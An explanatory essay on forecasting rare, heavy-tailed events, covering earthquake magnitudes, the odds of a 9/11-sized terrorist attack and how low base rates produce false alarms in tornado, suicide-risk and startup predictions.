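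Much stronger models have appeared since the 2025 test by El-Amrany and colleagues. A fair test of these models would need posts written after their training data ends. Otherwise the training data might show which posts became famous, and a model could appear to predict outcomes that were already in its training data.

### Earthquake magnitudes

Earthquake sizes also have a heavy-tailed distribution. Under the Gutenberg-Richter law, the standard description of these sizes, earthquakes one unit of magnitude larger are about ten times rarer. They also release about 32 times as much energy, so the energies follow a power law with a tail exponent a of about two-thirds.

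Seismologists can forecast some things about earthquakes quite well, because they know which faults are active and that one earthquake tends to trigger others nearby. The usual forecasting model, ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), is a branching process much like the one for cascades, in which larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. But ETAS draws every magnitude independently from the same distribution, so a region's history affects when and where the next earthquake is likely, but not its size. After a large shock, the forecast chance of another large one rises only because earthquakes of every size become more likely.

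*How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) reviews the evidence against an older theory that would have made earthquake size much easier to predict. The theory held that each section of a fault breaks repeatedly in "characteristic" earthquakes of similar size, at fairly regular intervals. But earthquake catalogues do not show the expected peak at a characteristic magnitude, the intervals vary a good deal, and a well-known forecast for Parkfield, California, failed.

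*Earthquake magnitudes depend on seismic history* (Berman, Zlydenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network called MAGNET to look for subtler patterns. MAGNET takes the record of earlier earthquakes in a region, along with the time and place of the next one, and gives a probability for each possible magnitude. No real forecaster knows that time and place in advance, but the researchers supplied them to separate the question of size from the question of when and where.

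On later earthquakes in Southern California, Japan and New Zealand, MAGNET gained about 0.07 bit per earthquake over the Gutenberg-Richter law. The gain for one earthquake is

log₂(probability under MAGNET / probability under Gutenberg-Richter)

where both probabilities are for the magnitude that actually occurred. An average of 0.07 means that MAGNET typically gave the true magnitude about 5% more probability than the standard law did. For comparison, learning that a coin lands heads 65% of the time, when one had assumed 50%, is also worth about 0.07 bit per toss. Over 100 earthquakes the gain adds up to 7 bits, or odds of 128 to 1 in favour of MAGNET, so a gain can be easy to detect in a long record and still say very little about the next earthquake.

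For a few large earthquakes the gain was much bigger. For the magnitude 7.1 main shock at Ridgecrest, California, in 2019, it was 3.7 bits, which means 13 times the probability under the standard law. With the values that Berman and colleagues fitted for the region, the standard Gutenberg-Richter law gives an earthquake above their threshold of magnitude 2.4 about one chance in 146,000 of reaching 7.1. Thirteen times that is still only about one in 11,000. MAGNET did worse than the standard law just after Ridgecrest, and also after the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake in New Zealand.

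### The dispute over missing earthquakes

Some seismologists doubt that magnitudes depend on earlier earthquakes at all. The waves from a large earthquake temporarily hide many of the smaller ones that follow, so the catalogue omits them. A model trained on such data can appear to predict larger magnitudes after a large earthquake when only the instruments' ability to detect small ones has changed.

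Berman and colleagues tried to remove this effect by estimating the smallest magnitude that the instruments could reliably detect at each moment and scoring only earthquakes above it. MAGNET still did better than nearly all the alternative forecasts under several ways of estimating that limit. The exception was New Zealand, where a Gutenberg-Richter law that varied from place to place did slightly better.

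This correction works only if the estimated limits are right. Corrado, Herrmann and Marzocchi (2025), in *Earthquake Magnitude Correlations Expose Short-Term Catalog Incompleteness*, argue that the usual methods overlook many gaps in earthquake catalogs. They found a clear correlation between successive magnitudes in the shocks before the Ridgecrest main shock, and reproduced it in simulations by removing small earthquakes as poor detection would. They found the same pattern across Southern California, including in sequences without a large earthquake.

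Petrillo and Zhuang (2023), in *Verifying the magnitude dependence in earthquake occurrence*, likewise found no dependence between magnitudes in an Italian sequence when they used only earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more. When they included smaller earthquakes, they found a correlation, which they attributed to missing events. Zhuang and Sornette also describe a neural-network test in which Zhan and colleagues (2026) found no significant dependence in several California catalogues.

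By contrast, *A positive answer on the existence of correlations between positive earthquake magnitude differences* (Lippiello, de Arcangelis and Godano, 2024) reported correlations in California, using a test designed to be less sensitive to missing events. Zhuang and Sornette reviewed all this work in July 2026 and judged a strong, practically useful dependence unlikely, but thought a subtle one remained possible.

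Four months later, Sornette and Petrillo (2026) reported evidence for a subtle dependence in *Earthquake magnitude dependence*. They tested a theory in which each earthquake tends to trigger others of roughly its own magnitude. In this theory, the number of triggered earthquakes falls with magnitude more gently than usual up to the magnitude of the earthquake that triggered them, and more steeply above it. This change of slope helps distinguish the effect from missing data, because missing small earthquakes would distort the distribution about two magnitude units or more below the triggering earthquake's magnitude, not at that magnitude.

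The theory was fitted to data from before 2019 and tested on 9,568 earthquakes in Southern California from 2019 to 2022. It outperformed a local Gutenberg-Richter law by about 0.014 bit per earthquake, which means it gave the true magnitude about 1% more probability on average. Moving the change of slope by a quarter of a magnitude unit in either direction removed more than half of the theory's advantage over a smoother model. The theory also outperformed that model on data from 2023 to 2025, without refitting.

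This is the best evidence so far that the effect is more than a flaw in the catalogue. However, part of the gain came from two swarms of earthquakes, and above magnitude 2.5 there were too few events to tell the competing laws apart. It is still unknown whether the pattern holds for earthquakes large enough to do damage.

### What the plateau shows

On Twitter, accuracy stopped improving once the model had the author's past success. One explanation is that past success already reflects most of what anyone could know beforehand about a post's chances. A large audience, loyal followers, a gift for writing and a popular subject all lead to retweets, so they raise the author's average. Martin and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits the lower ceilings on accuracy in their simulations of posts that differed in quality.

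But the right features may also be missing. An author's average doesn't reflect what is new about the next post, such as whether it breaks a story, whether a rival made the same joke an hour ago, or what else is competing for attention. Some of this information exists before the post goes out, but the Twitter study did not measure it. The features it did add overlapped heavily with the author's record, so even if they add nothing to the prediction, features that measure something else still might.

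The Reddit studies weaken this second explanation a little. Better processing of text and images did not make content a strong predictor, and adding Wikipedia data in an attempt to measure public interest directly hardly helped. But none of these studies combined a modern model of the content with the author's full record and tested the result on later posts. Such a test would show whether content can distinguish between posts by the same author.

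Zhuang and Sornette have a way of setting out the problem that applies beyond earthquakes. They measure predictability as a reduction in uncertainty compared with complete randomness, and divide it into three parts:

total predictability = what the best existing model captures + what a new model adds + the remaining gap

The last part depends on the true process, which nobody knows, so researchers cannot measure it directly. If a new model predicts better than the old ones, the old plateau was not the limit, but a failure to improve is much weaker evidence that it was, because a later model might succeed.

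One partial check is to compare how well a model predicts real data with how well it predicts data simulated from the model itself. Suppose a forecaster says that a coin lands heads one time in three, when the truth is one in four. The forecaster's average error would be 0.92 bits on tosses simulated from the forecast and 0.83 bits on real tosses, so the real coin is more predictable than the model implies.

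The check can also completely fail to detect that a forecaster lacks useful information. Suppose half of a set of coins always land heads and the other half always land tails, and a forecaster who cannot tell them apart says 50% for every toss. The average error is exactly 1 bit on both real and simulated data, so the forecaster passes the check, even though someone who could tell the coins apart would predict every toss correctly. Similarly, when forecasts of cascade size stop improving, the forecasters may still lack information that would improve them.

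A platform could settle much of this by showing the same posts to separate audiences, as the Music Lab experiment did with songs. If a post spread much further in one audience than in another, unmeasured features of the post could not explain the difference.

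## Estimating the odds of sizes rarely or never seen

A forecaster who cannot tell which event will be enormous can still try to estimate how often enormous events occur. An insurer could use that estimate, and so could a government deciding how many hospital beds to hold in reserve. But the sizes that matter most have few or no past examples, so forecasters fit a curve to the largest events on record and extend it to estimate how often larger ones occur.

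### Fitting a tail

The forecaster first chooses the threshold x_min and keeps only the k events above it, because the far more numerous small events would otherwise dominate the fit. For a power law, the tail exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable is

a = k / (sum of ln(size / x_min) over the k events)

The standard error of this estimate, its typical error from sampling, is about a/√k. The chance that an event is larger than x is the share of events above the threshold multiplied by (x / x_min)^(−a).

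Suppose 50 events lie above the threshold and the estimate is a = 1.4, with a standard error of 0.2. About one in 630 of the events above the threshold should then be more than 100 times as large as the threshold. If a is one standard error lower or higher, the figure becomes one in 250 or one in 1,600, a sixfold range from ordinary sampling error. Because the error is in the exponent, its effect grows with event size. One standard error changes the estimated chance by a factor of 1.6 at ten times the threshold, 2.5 at 100 times and almost 4 at 1,000 times.

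More data would help, but the easiest way to get more is to lower the threshold, which brings in smaller events that may not follow the same curve. The standard error also doesn't account for the possibility that the power law is the wrong curve or that it stops holding beyond the data.

### How often records fall

The largest event on record is a poor guide to how large events can get. Suppose sizes are independent draws from an unchanging power law, and the next period has as many events as the whole record so far. The largest event of the two periods combined is then equally likely to fall in either, so the record has an even chance of being broken.

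The chance that the new period's largest event is more than c times the old record is

1 / (1 + c^a)

This follows from multiplying every past size by c. Under a power law, past events above any high level then become c^a times as common as new ones, so one in every 1 + c^a events above that level is new. That is also the chance that the largest event is new, which would make it more than c times the old record. With a = 1.4, the chance of at least doubling the record is 27%, the chance of reaching five times the record is about 10%, and the chance of reaching ten times is about 4%.

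Deaths in war appear to have an even heavier tail. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives density exponents between 1.54 and 1.64 for three databases of deaths in conflict, so a is only about 0.6. If that held for conflicts of any size, there would be more than a one-in-four chance of a conflict at least five times deadlier than any in the record during the next period of the same length.

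### What this does to tests on later events

Out-of-sample tests are less reliable with heavy tails, because the later events may not include any that would expose a model's mistake. A forecaster who claims that nothing can exceed the old record will be right in half of all test periods as long as the original one, and a forecaster who claims that nothing can exceed five times that record will be right in about nine out of ten.

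Averages also settle slowly, so a model's average error on the test data may be far from its long-run value. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure of this called kappa (κ). Let M(n) be the average distance between the sum of n independent draws and the sum's expected value. Kappa is the number that makes

M(n) = M(1) × n^(1/(2 − κ))

The error in the average of the draws is M(n)/n. Under a bell curve, κ is 0 and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If κ were 1, more data would not reduce the error. The errors in the last column follow from Taleb's κ values for a pure power law, measured over the first 100 draws.

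| Distribution | κ | Error in the average of 100 draws, as a share of the error in one draw |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0 | 10% |
| Power law, a = 3 | 0.28 | 15% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 0.45 | 19% |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 0.63 | 29% |
| Power law, a = 1.25 | 0.77 | 42% |

At a = 1.5, it takes about 400 draws to match the accuracy of 30 draws from a bell curve. Taleb gives much higher figures, 543 draws for a = 3 and more than a billion for a = 1.14, the exponent behind the popular "80/20" rule. But his conversion formula, n^(1/(1 − κ)), does not follow from his definition of kappa, which leads to n^((2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ)). With that formula, a = 3 needs only 60 or 70 draws and a = 1.14 needs a few million, which is still far more than anyone studying wars or terrorist attacks could hope to have.

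A single giant event can also decide which of two models has the higher R². In an invented test set, the average attack kills four people and one attack kills 2,749, which puts the giant's squared distance from the average at about 7.5 million. The squared distances of all the other attacks add up to 1.5 million. A model that forecasts every ordinary attack perfectly but predicts the average for the giant has an R² of 17%. A model that predicts the average for every ordinary attack but gets the giant right by luck has an R² of 83%. If the giant falls just outside the test period, the two scores become 100% and 0%.

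Some models cannot forecast a record-breaking event. A regression forest, the kind of model that Martin and colleagues used for Twitter, sorts training cases into groups and forecasts the average outcome of the group that a new case resembles. If a group contains cascades of 2,000, 40, 30, 20 and 10 reshares, the forecast for a similar post is 420. Because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, no post can get a forecast above the largest cascade in the training data.

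### The odds of an attack like 9/11

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied tail fitting to test whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier among deadly terrorist attacks. They used the RAND-MIPT database, which lists 13,274 such attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and records 2,749 deaths in New York on 9/11. The next deadliest attack, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500.

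They removed 9/11 from the data and fitted a power law to the rest. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the smallest maximum gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. That threshold was ten deaths, which left 994 attacks and gave a = 1.4.

In the estimate's core calculation, an attack above the threshold has about a one in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749 people, from (2,749/10)^(−1.4). Over 994 such attacks, the chance that at least one kills that many is 32%.

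Clauset and Woodard then allowed for sampling error with a bootstrap. They drew a new list of attacks at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, refitted the curve and recalculated the chance. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also tried a log-normal curve and a stretched exponential, whose tail falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential's but eventually faster than a power law's.

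| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential, threshold 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, threshold 10 | 11% | 6–17% |

The three curves nearly coincide over the range of the data, so statistical tests could not distinguish them. But the highest estimate of the probability of an event as large as 9/11 is three times the lowest. All three estimates are well above 1%, the threshold Clauset and Woodard used to define an outlier, so they concluded that 9/11 was not one.

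The gap between 9/11 and Sinjar supports the same conclusion. Under a power law with a = 1.4, the largest event in a long record is at least 5.5 times the size of the second largest about 9% of the time, so a gap that large is unusual but needs no special explanation.

The estimates vary considerably with the threshold and the data. In an earlier report, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, fitted a power law to all deadly attacks rather than only the larger ones. Clauset and Woodard repeated that calculation with corrected inputs and got 18%. They consider this too low because the fitted curve implies that 4% of deadly attacks kill at least ten people, whereas 7.5% did.

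For attacks in developed countries alone, the estimate was 3% with a threshold set by the method and 23% with one fixed at ten deaths. Data from the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gave 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

### Objections from other statisticians

The journal printed six comments on the paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one, Reich and Porter (2013) refitted the data with a generalized Pareto distribution, a family of curves that includes the power law, the exponential and curves with a hard upper limit. In theory, some member of the family should approximate almost any tail above a high enough threshold. A shape parameter, ξ, sets the kind of tail. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with a = 1/ξ, and a negative ξ gives an upper limit.

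| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | ξ | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 9% | 3–18% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1% | 0–7% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | about 0% | 0–0.2% |

Reich and Porter thought, based on a standard diagnostic plot, that ten deaths was too low a threshold for their curve and that 100 was clearly high enough. With a threshold of 100, 9/11 looks like an outlier after all. They also doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11. They point out that in the southern United States, ordinary thunderstorms produce most rainfall while tropical storms produce most of the extremes, so data on thunderstorms are a dubious guide to the worst floods.

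The near-zero estimate also deserves caution because it extrapolates from 33 attacks, none of which killed more than about 500 people, to a size more than five times larger. Leaving out 9/11, the largest of 34 attacks, also makes the tail look noticeably lighter, whereas leaving it out of a sample of nearly a thousand barely changes the fit. Reich and Porter acknowledge that the power-law estimate is much less sensitive to the threshold than theirs.

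Mohler (2013) found a weakness in the way Clauset and Woodard chose the threshold. Their method judges fit by the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the model and the data, but far out in the tail both curves are so close to 1 that even a bad fit produces a tiny gap. If one attack in 1,000 exceeds some size under the model but four in 1,000 do in the data, the gap is only 0.003. The method can therefore choose a curve that fits mid-sized attacks well and the deadliest ones badly.

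Mohler found that the power law fitted to attacks with explosives did not fit the 40 to 50 deadliest cases. Letting the exponent change at 80 deaths cut the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized bombing from 37% to about 4%. However, he chose the threshold of 80 by eye, and the evidence that the exponent changes is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

He also found that, with a = 1.4, the power law gives a 1% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks would kill more than 37,000 people. Mohler asks whether attackers with knives or guns could kill nearly that many. If they couldn't, the same power law, which has no upper limit, cannot apply to every kind of attack. Schoenberg (2013) suggests a tapered Pareto distribution, which follows a power law at smaller sizes and falls exponentially at very large ones. Seismologists have found it fits some earthquake catalogues slightly better than a pure power law,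 and under it 9/11 might be an outlier.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the uncertainty intervals on artificial data for which they knew the true chance. The 90% intervals contained it about 90% of the time in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. So even the wide intervals in Clauset and Woodard's results may be too narrow.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defend simple curves because raising the threshold shrinks the sample, and a flexible curve fitted to a small sample can easily follow chance patterns in the data. They also give some priority to the power law because it was the only candidate with published explanations of how terrorism might produce it, though they accept that researchers still dispute those explanations. They say that statistics has no clear answer for how to choose the threshold or how to compare curves fitted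 to samples of different sizes.

The estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack between 1968 and 2007 therefore ranges from almost zero to more than a half. The data are enough to reject confident claims that such an attack was bound to happen, but not to establish that it was very unlikely, because every near-zero estimate depends on assumptions about a range of sizes in which there are no other attacks.

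### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also made a forecast for the following decade, this time with 9/11 in the data. The forecast depends on the number of attacks, so they gave three scenarios: about 400 deadly attacks a year, as around 2000; about 2,000, as in 2007; and about 10,000.

| Curve | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
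| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

Mohler observed that most of the spread, from 4% to 94%, comes from the number of attacks rather than the choice of curve. He fitted a model in which the rate of attacks varies randomly but tends to return to its long-run average. Its forecasts for the number of attacks with at least ten deaths in 2012–2021 fell mostly between 1,000 and 3,000, compared with about 1,650 in the middle scenario.

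No attack between 2012 and 2021 was as deadly as 9/11, which was still the deadliest terrorist attack since 1970 even after Hamas's attack in October 2023, according to *Hamas's October 7 Attack* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The deadliest attack of that decade was the Islamic State's at Tikrit, Iraq, in 2014, which killed 1,700 people according to Statista's *Deadliest terrorist attacks worldwide from 1970 to January 2024*. If Clauset and Woodard had asked whether any attack in the decade would kill at least 1,500 people, the answer would have been yes.

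Establishing which scenario came closest is harder. The Global Terrorism Database, which START maintains at the University of Maryland, recorded nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014 and nearly 8,500 in 2019, according to START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020). These figures include attacks that killed nobody. Between 1970 and 2007, 39% of the attacks in the database were deadly. If that share held, there were roughly 6,600 deadly attacks in 2014 and 3,300 in 2019.

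But this database contains nearly three times as many deadly attacks for the years up to 2007 as the RAND-MIPT list used for the forecast. A rough adjustment for this difference brings the numbers back to around the middle scenario.

In the middle scenario, the chance of a decade with no such attack was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal, so the quiet decade favours the log-normal over the power law by only 1.5 to 1. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three curves should now give the power law about 26%, the stretched exponential 34% and the log-normal 40%. If there had been 10,000 deadly attacks a year, the same outcome would favour the log-normal over the power law by more than 6 to 1. The later section on testing forecasts of extremes covers how many such decades a proper test would need.

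### When the process changes

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. White (2013) gives an example of how badly that assumption can fail for rare events. By 1864 nobody had assassinated an American president, so a forecast based only on history would have been zero assassinations for the next 40 years. Assassins killed three presidents between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who extended that rate would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

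Terrorism has changed at least as much. Gill (2013) notes that home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply after groups such as the Provisional IRA disappeared, while attacks in Eastern Europe, once almost unknown, became regular after the Soviet Union collapsed. The RAND-MIPT data show 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, and much of the rise was in Iraq and Afghanistan.

A change in the number of events is the easier kind to handle. If the next period has m times as many events as the record so far, the chance that at least one exceeds c times the old record is m / (m + c^a). With a = 1.4, having five times as many events raises the chance of exceeding five times the old record from about 10% to 34%. A forecaster can try a range of values for m, much as Clauset and Woodard did with their scenarios.

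The number of very deadly attacks can rise quickly. Apart from 9/11, the RAND-MIPT record contains 33 attacks with more than 100 deaths in four decades. START's *Country Reports on Terrorism* lists 20 in 2014, 14 in 2015 and ten in 2016, partly because START's database uses a broader definition. Still, with a = 1.4, the chance that at least one of those 44 attacks would reach the size of 9/11 would have been about one in three.

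A change in the shape of the tail is a worse problem because detecting it takes many large events. The best evidence that the shape has stayed fairly stable is that about 8% of deadly attacks killed at least ten people throughout 1998–2007, even as the total rose twentyfold. Clauset and Woodard rely on this when they apply the same share to the next decade. But this stability is weak evidence about the share that kill at least 1,000, since a new weapon or kind of target could change that share without visibly affecting the share that kill at least ten.

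Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in the world. Before 1998 the RAND-MIPT database covered mainly international attacks, whose tail is much heavier (a = 0.9). *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) warns that many countries may have under-reported the severity of attacks before 2000. Definitions matter most for the largest events, because including or excluding one of them can change the estimated tail more than hundreds of ordinary attacks do. The second-deadliest event in the Global Terrorism Database up to 2007, a massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in 1994, is absent from the RAND-MIPT list. CSIS excludes killings that formed part of a genocide.

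### Dragon kings

Tail fitting also assumes that large events are bigger versions of small ones. The physicist Didier Sornette has argued since 2009 that some large events, which he calls "dragon kings", stand apart from the rest of the distribution because a mechanism of their own, such as runaway feedback, drives them. If he is right, extrapolating from smaller events would underestimate how often dragon kings occur. But the mechanism may also leave signs as it builds up, so someone who understood it might be able to predict a dragon king.

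The branching process shows how this could work. While R is below 1, the sizes of cascades form a smooth curve with a cut-off. If R rises to 1.5 in a population of a million people who mix at random, about 42% of cascades still die out while small. Nearly all the rest grow to around 583,000 members before they run short of new people. These giant cascades form a separate cluster of sizes, which no amount of data from the period when R was below 1 would have revealed. Someone who could measure R would know beforehand that giant cascades had become possible and how large they would be, but not which cascades would grow that large.

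There is little evidence for such a separate class in terrorism. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, reject the common view that the deadliest attacks are different in kind, because one distribution fits attacks of all sizes. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a mixture of different kinds of attack might also resemble a single power law, as Ferres and Gonçalves found a mixture of different kinds of trip can. Mohler notes that the database lists 9/11 under "other" weapons, and that the estimated chance of such an attack from that category alone was about 6%, much lower than the chance for all attacks together. If planning and coordination set 9/11 apart from ordinary bombings and shootings, pooling it with them could hide the difference.

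Being an outlier would not by itself make an event foreseeable. An attack could have an unusual cause that nobody outside the plot could observe, but an event that fits the curve might still give plenty of warning. To support the claim that dragon kings are predictable, researchers would have to name the warning signs in advance and then count how often those signs appear without a giant event following.

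## How low base rates produce false alarms

In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, three in four alarms were false because ordinary posts far outnumbered large ones. The share of false alarms rises as large events become rarer.

Precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be right, depends on three numbers. Large events that set off an alarm make up a share of all cases equal to hit rate × base rate. Ordinary events that set one off make up a share equal to false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate). So

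precision = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence.

Suppose that 100 of a million posts will become large, and that a forecaster has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, far better than the ex-ante models for Reddit achieved. The forecaster catches 90 of the large posts but also raises false alarms for 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 posts. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90/10,089, or 0.9%. If one post in 100 became large, the same forecaster would have a precision of 48%.

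Catching all 100 large posts would raise the 0.9% only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

### How strong the evidence has to be

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely an alarm is before a large event than before an ordinary one. For this forecaster it is 90. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 9,999, so the likelihood ratio must be about 10,000 for an alarm to make a large event as likely as not. With a 90% hit rate, the forecaster would reach that ratio only if it raised false alarms on no more than about one in 11,000 ordinary posts.

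Several weaker signals can together provide evidence that strong. Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 90, have a combined ratio of 8,100, which would give a post a 45% chance of becoming large. But Vrieze (2016) warns in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides for psychologists, that valid and independent tests are rare. An author's follower count and past success, for example, both reflect audience size, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

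The base rate also depends on the size threshold for calling a post large. With a tail exponent of 1.4, raising that threshold tenfold makes large posts 25 times rarer. Only about one alarm in 2,800 would then be right, unless the very largest posts are easier to recognise.

Narrowing the time window has the same effect. *Suicide risk assessment* (2026) models the period after patients leave a psychiatric hospital. Over a year, there are about 77 false alarms for each correct one, but over a single day, at least 4,600. Both figures are calculated from published rates and assume that the assessment's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same over a day as over a year. Forecasters face the same difficulty if they have to name the day of an earthquake or attack.

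### Finley's tornado forecasts

Weather forecasters were arguing about this problem in the 1880s, as Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, stating whether conditions favoured tornadoes. His results for March to May 1884 were:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
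|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Compared with never raising an alarm, each correct alarm adds one correct forecast and each false alarm removes one. Finley's alarms added 28 and removed 72. A forecaster who raises alarms is therefore more accurate than one who never does only if more than half of the alarms are right.

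Yet Finley's forecasts were informative. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of all cases but in 28% of those where he forecast one. If he had issued his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about two would have been right. Some of the 72 forecasts counted as false alarms may have been correct, since he acknowledged that reports of tornadoes were incomplete.

Gilbert proposed a score that removes the hits expected by luck, and Finley got 0.216 out of 1 on it. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gave Finley 0.523. When events are very rare, Peirce's score penalizes false alarms far less than Gilbert's does. The forecaster with a million posts would raise 111 false alarms for each correct one, yet score 0.89 on Peirce's measure and only 0.009 on Gilbert's.

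In Finley's table, 28 tornado forecasts were hits and 72 were false alarms, so the odds were about 5 to 2 against a hit. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from an Australian weather research centre, incorrectly gives these odds as roughly 45 to 1 in favour of a hit. In fact, the odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher after a "tornado" forecast than after a "no tornado" forecast.

### Tests for rare conditions

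Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, extended the argument to psychological tests in general. They argued that an efficient test must lead to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. They also complained that published work on tests "virtually never" reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test met this standard.

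Vrieze gives an example from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. When 45% of the people tested had the condition, one of its scales classified 88% of everyone tested correctly, compared with 55% for assuming that nobody had it. When only 16% had the condition, half of the positive results were wrong, and the scale's accuracy was 84%, the same as for assuming that nobody had it. With a looser cut-off, 62% of the positive results were wrong and accuracy fell to 74%, so assuming that nobody had the condition would have been correct more often than using the test.

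### High AUC, few correct alarms

The AUC avoids Finley's problem, since never raising an alarm scores only 0.5. But it compares a random large event with a random ordinary one, so it does not depend on how common each kind is. With an AUC of 0.99, a large post ranks above 99% of ordinary posts on average. In a million posts, an average of 10,000 ordinary ones still rank above each large one. Some large posts may be at the top of the list, but the AUC does not show whether they are.

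Research on predicting suicide and self-harm shows how far apart the measures can be. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. The AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.93. They then calculated the precision of a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results:

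| Outcome within one year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

A model in *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (2026) had an accuracy of 96% and an AUC of 0.87, but only 27% of its positive predictions were correct. Its results imply a base rate of about 2.7%, so a model that never predicted an attempt would have had an accuracy of about 97%.

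### Samples with too many large events

Because large events are rare, researchers often build samples in which they make up a much higher share than in the real world. This can help a model learn, but it inflates precision if the test sample has the same mix. The forecaster with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, tested on 100 large posts and 100 ordinary ones, would raise 90 correct alarms and one false one, giving a precision of 99% instead of 0.9%.

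Two studies in the review by Spittal and colleagues have the same likelihood ratio, 6.2. One is a Turkish study of 218 people, 45% of whom had attempted suicide, and its precision was 84%. The other followed 530,639 American mental-health outpatients, of whom 0.7% harmed themselves within 90 days. Its precision was 4%.

If researchers draw the large and ordinary events at random and report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, readers can calculate precision at the real base rate. That correction fails if the researchers leave out the difficult cases, because the measured false-alarm rate is then too low. The Turkish study compared patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, who are probably easier to distinguish from them than other patients are. The meme study that compared the top 5% of posts with the bottom 5% has a similar flaw.

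*From Ideas to Actions* (2026) tests software for judging technology startups. Successes make up 24.2% of its test pool but only 4.09% of the full group, and the paper warns that its scores describe only the pool. Recalculating at 4.09% would not give the precision a user should expect, because the pool contains only clear successes and clear failures, while 53% of the full group were ambiguous.

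A researcher can also choose a question to which the answer is yes about half the time. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, considered it artificial to fill a sample with large cascades. They took Facebook photos that had already reached a given number of reshares and asked which would pass the median final size for that group, which in their data was about double the current number. About half did, so the researchers did not have to discard ordinary cascades to balance the sample. But going from five reshares to 1,280 takes eight doublings, and if about half the photos make each one, only about one in 256 will get that far. A forecaster who can predict the next doubling well may still be unable to pick out that photo when it has five reshares.

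### Picking successful startups

Startups also produce a few enormous successes. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify successful founders from anonymised descriptions of their education and careers. A founder counted as successful if their company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed on the stock market at a valuation above that.

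Of the sample's 9,000 founders, 810 (9%) were successful, compared with a true base rate of 1.9%. The researchers raised the share to make the results more stable, and warned against applying them to real investing. The last column of the table shows precision recalculated at 1.9%, assuming each model's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

| Model | Hit rate | Precision in the sample (9%) | Precision at the real base rate (1.9%) |
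|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0% | 59.1% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 53.7% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 29.1% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 69.1% | 12.6% | 3% |

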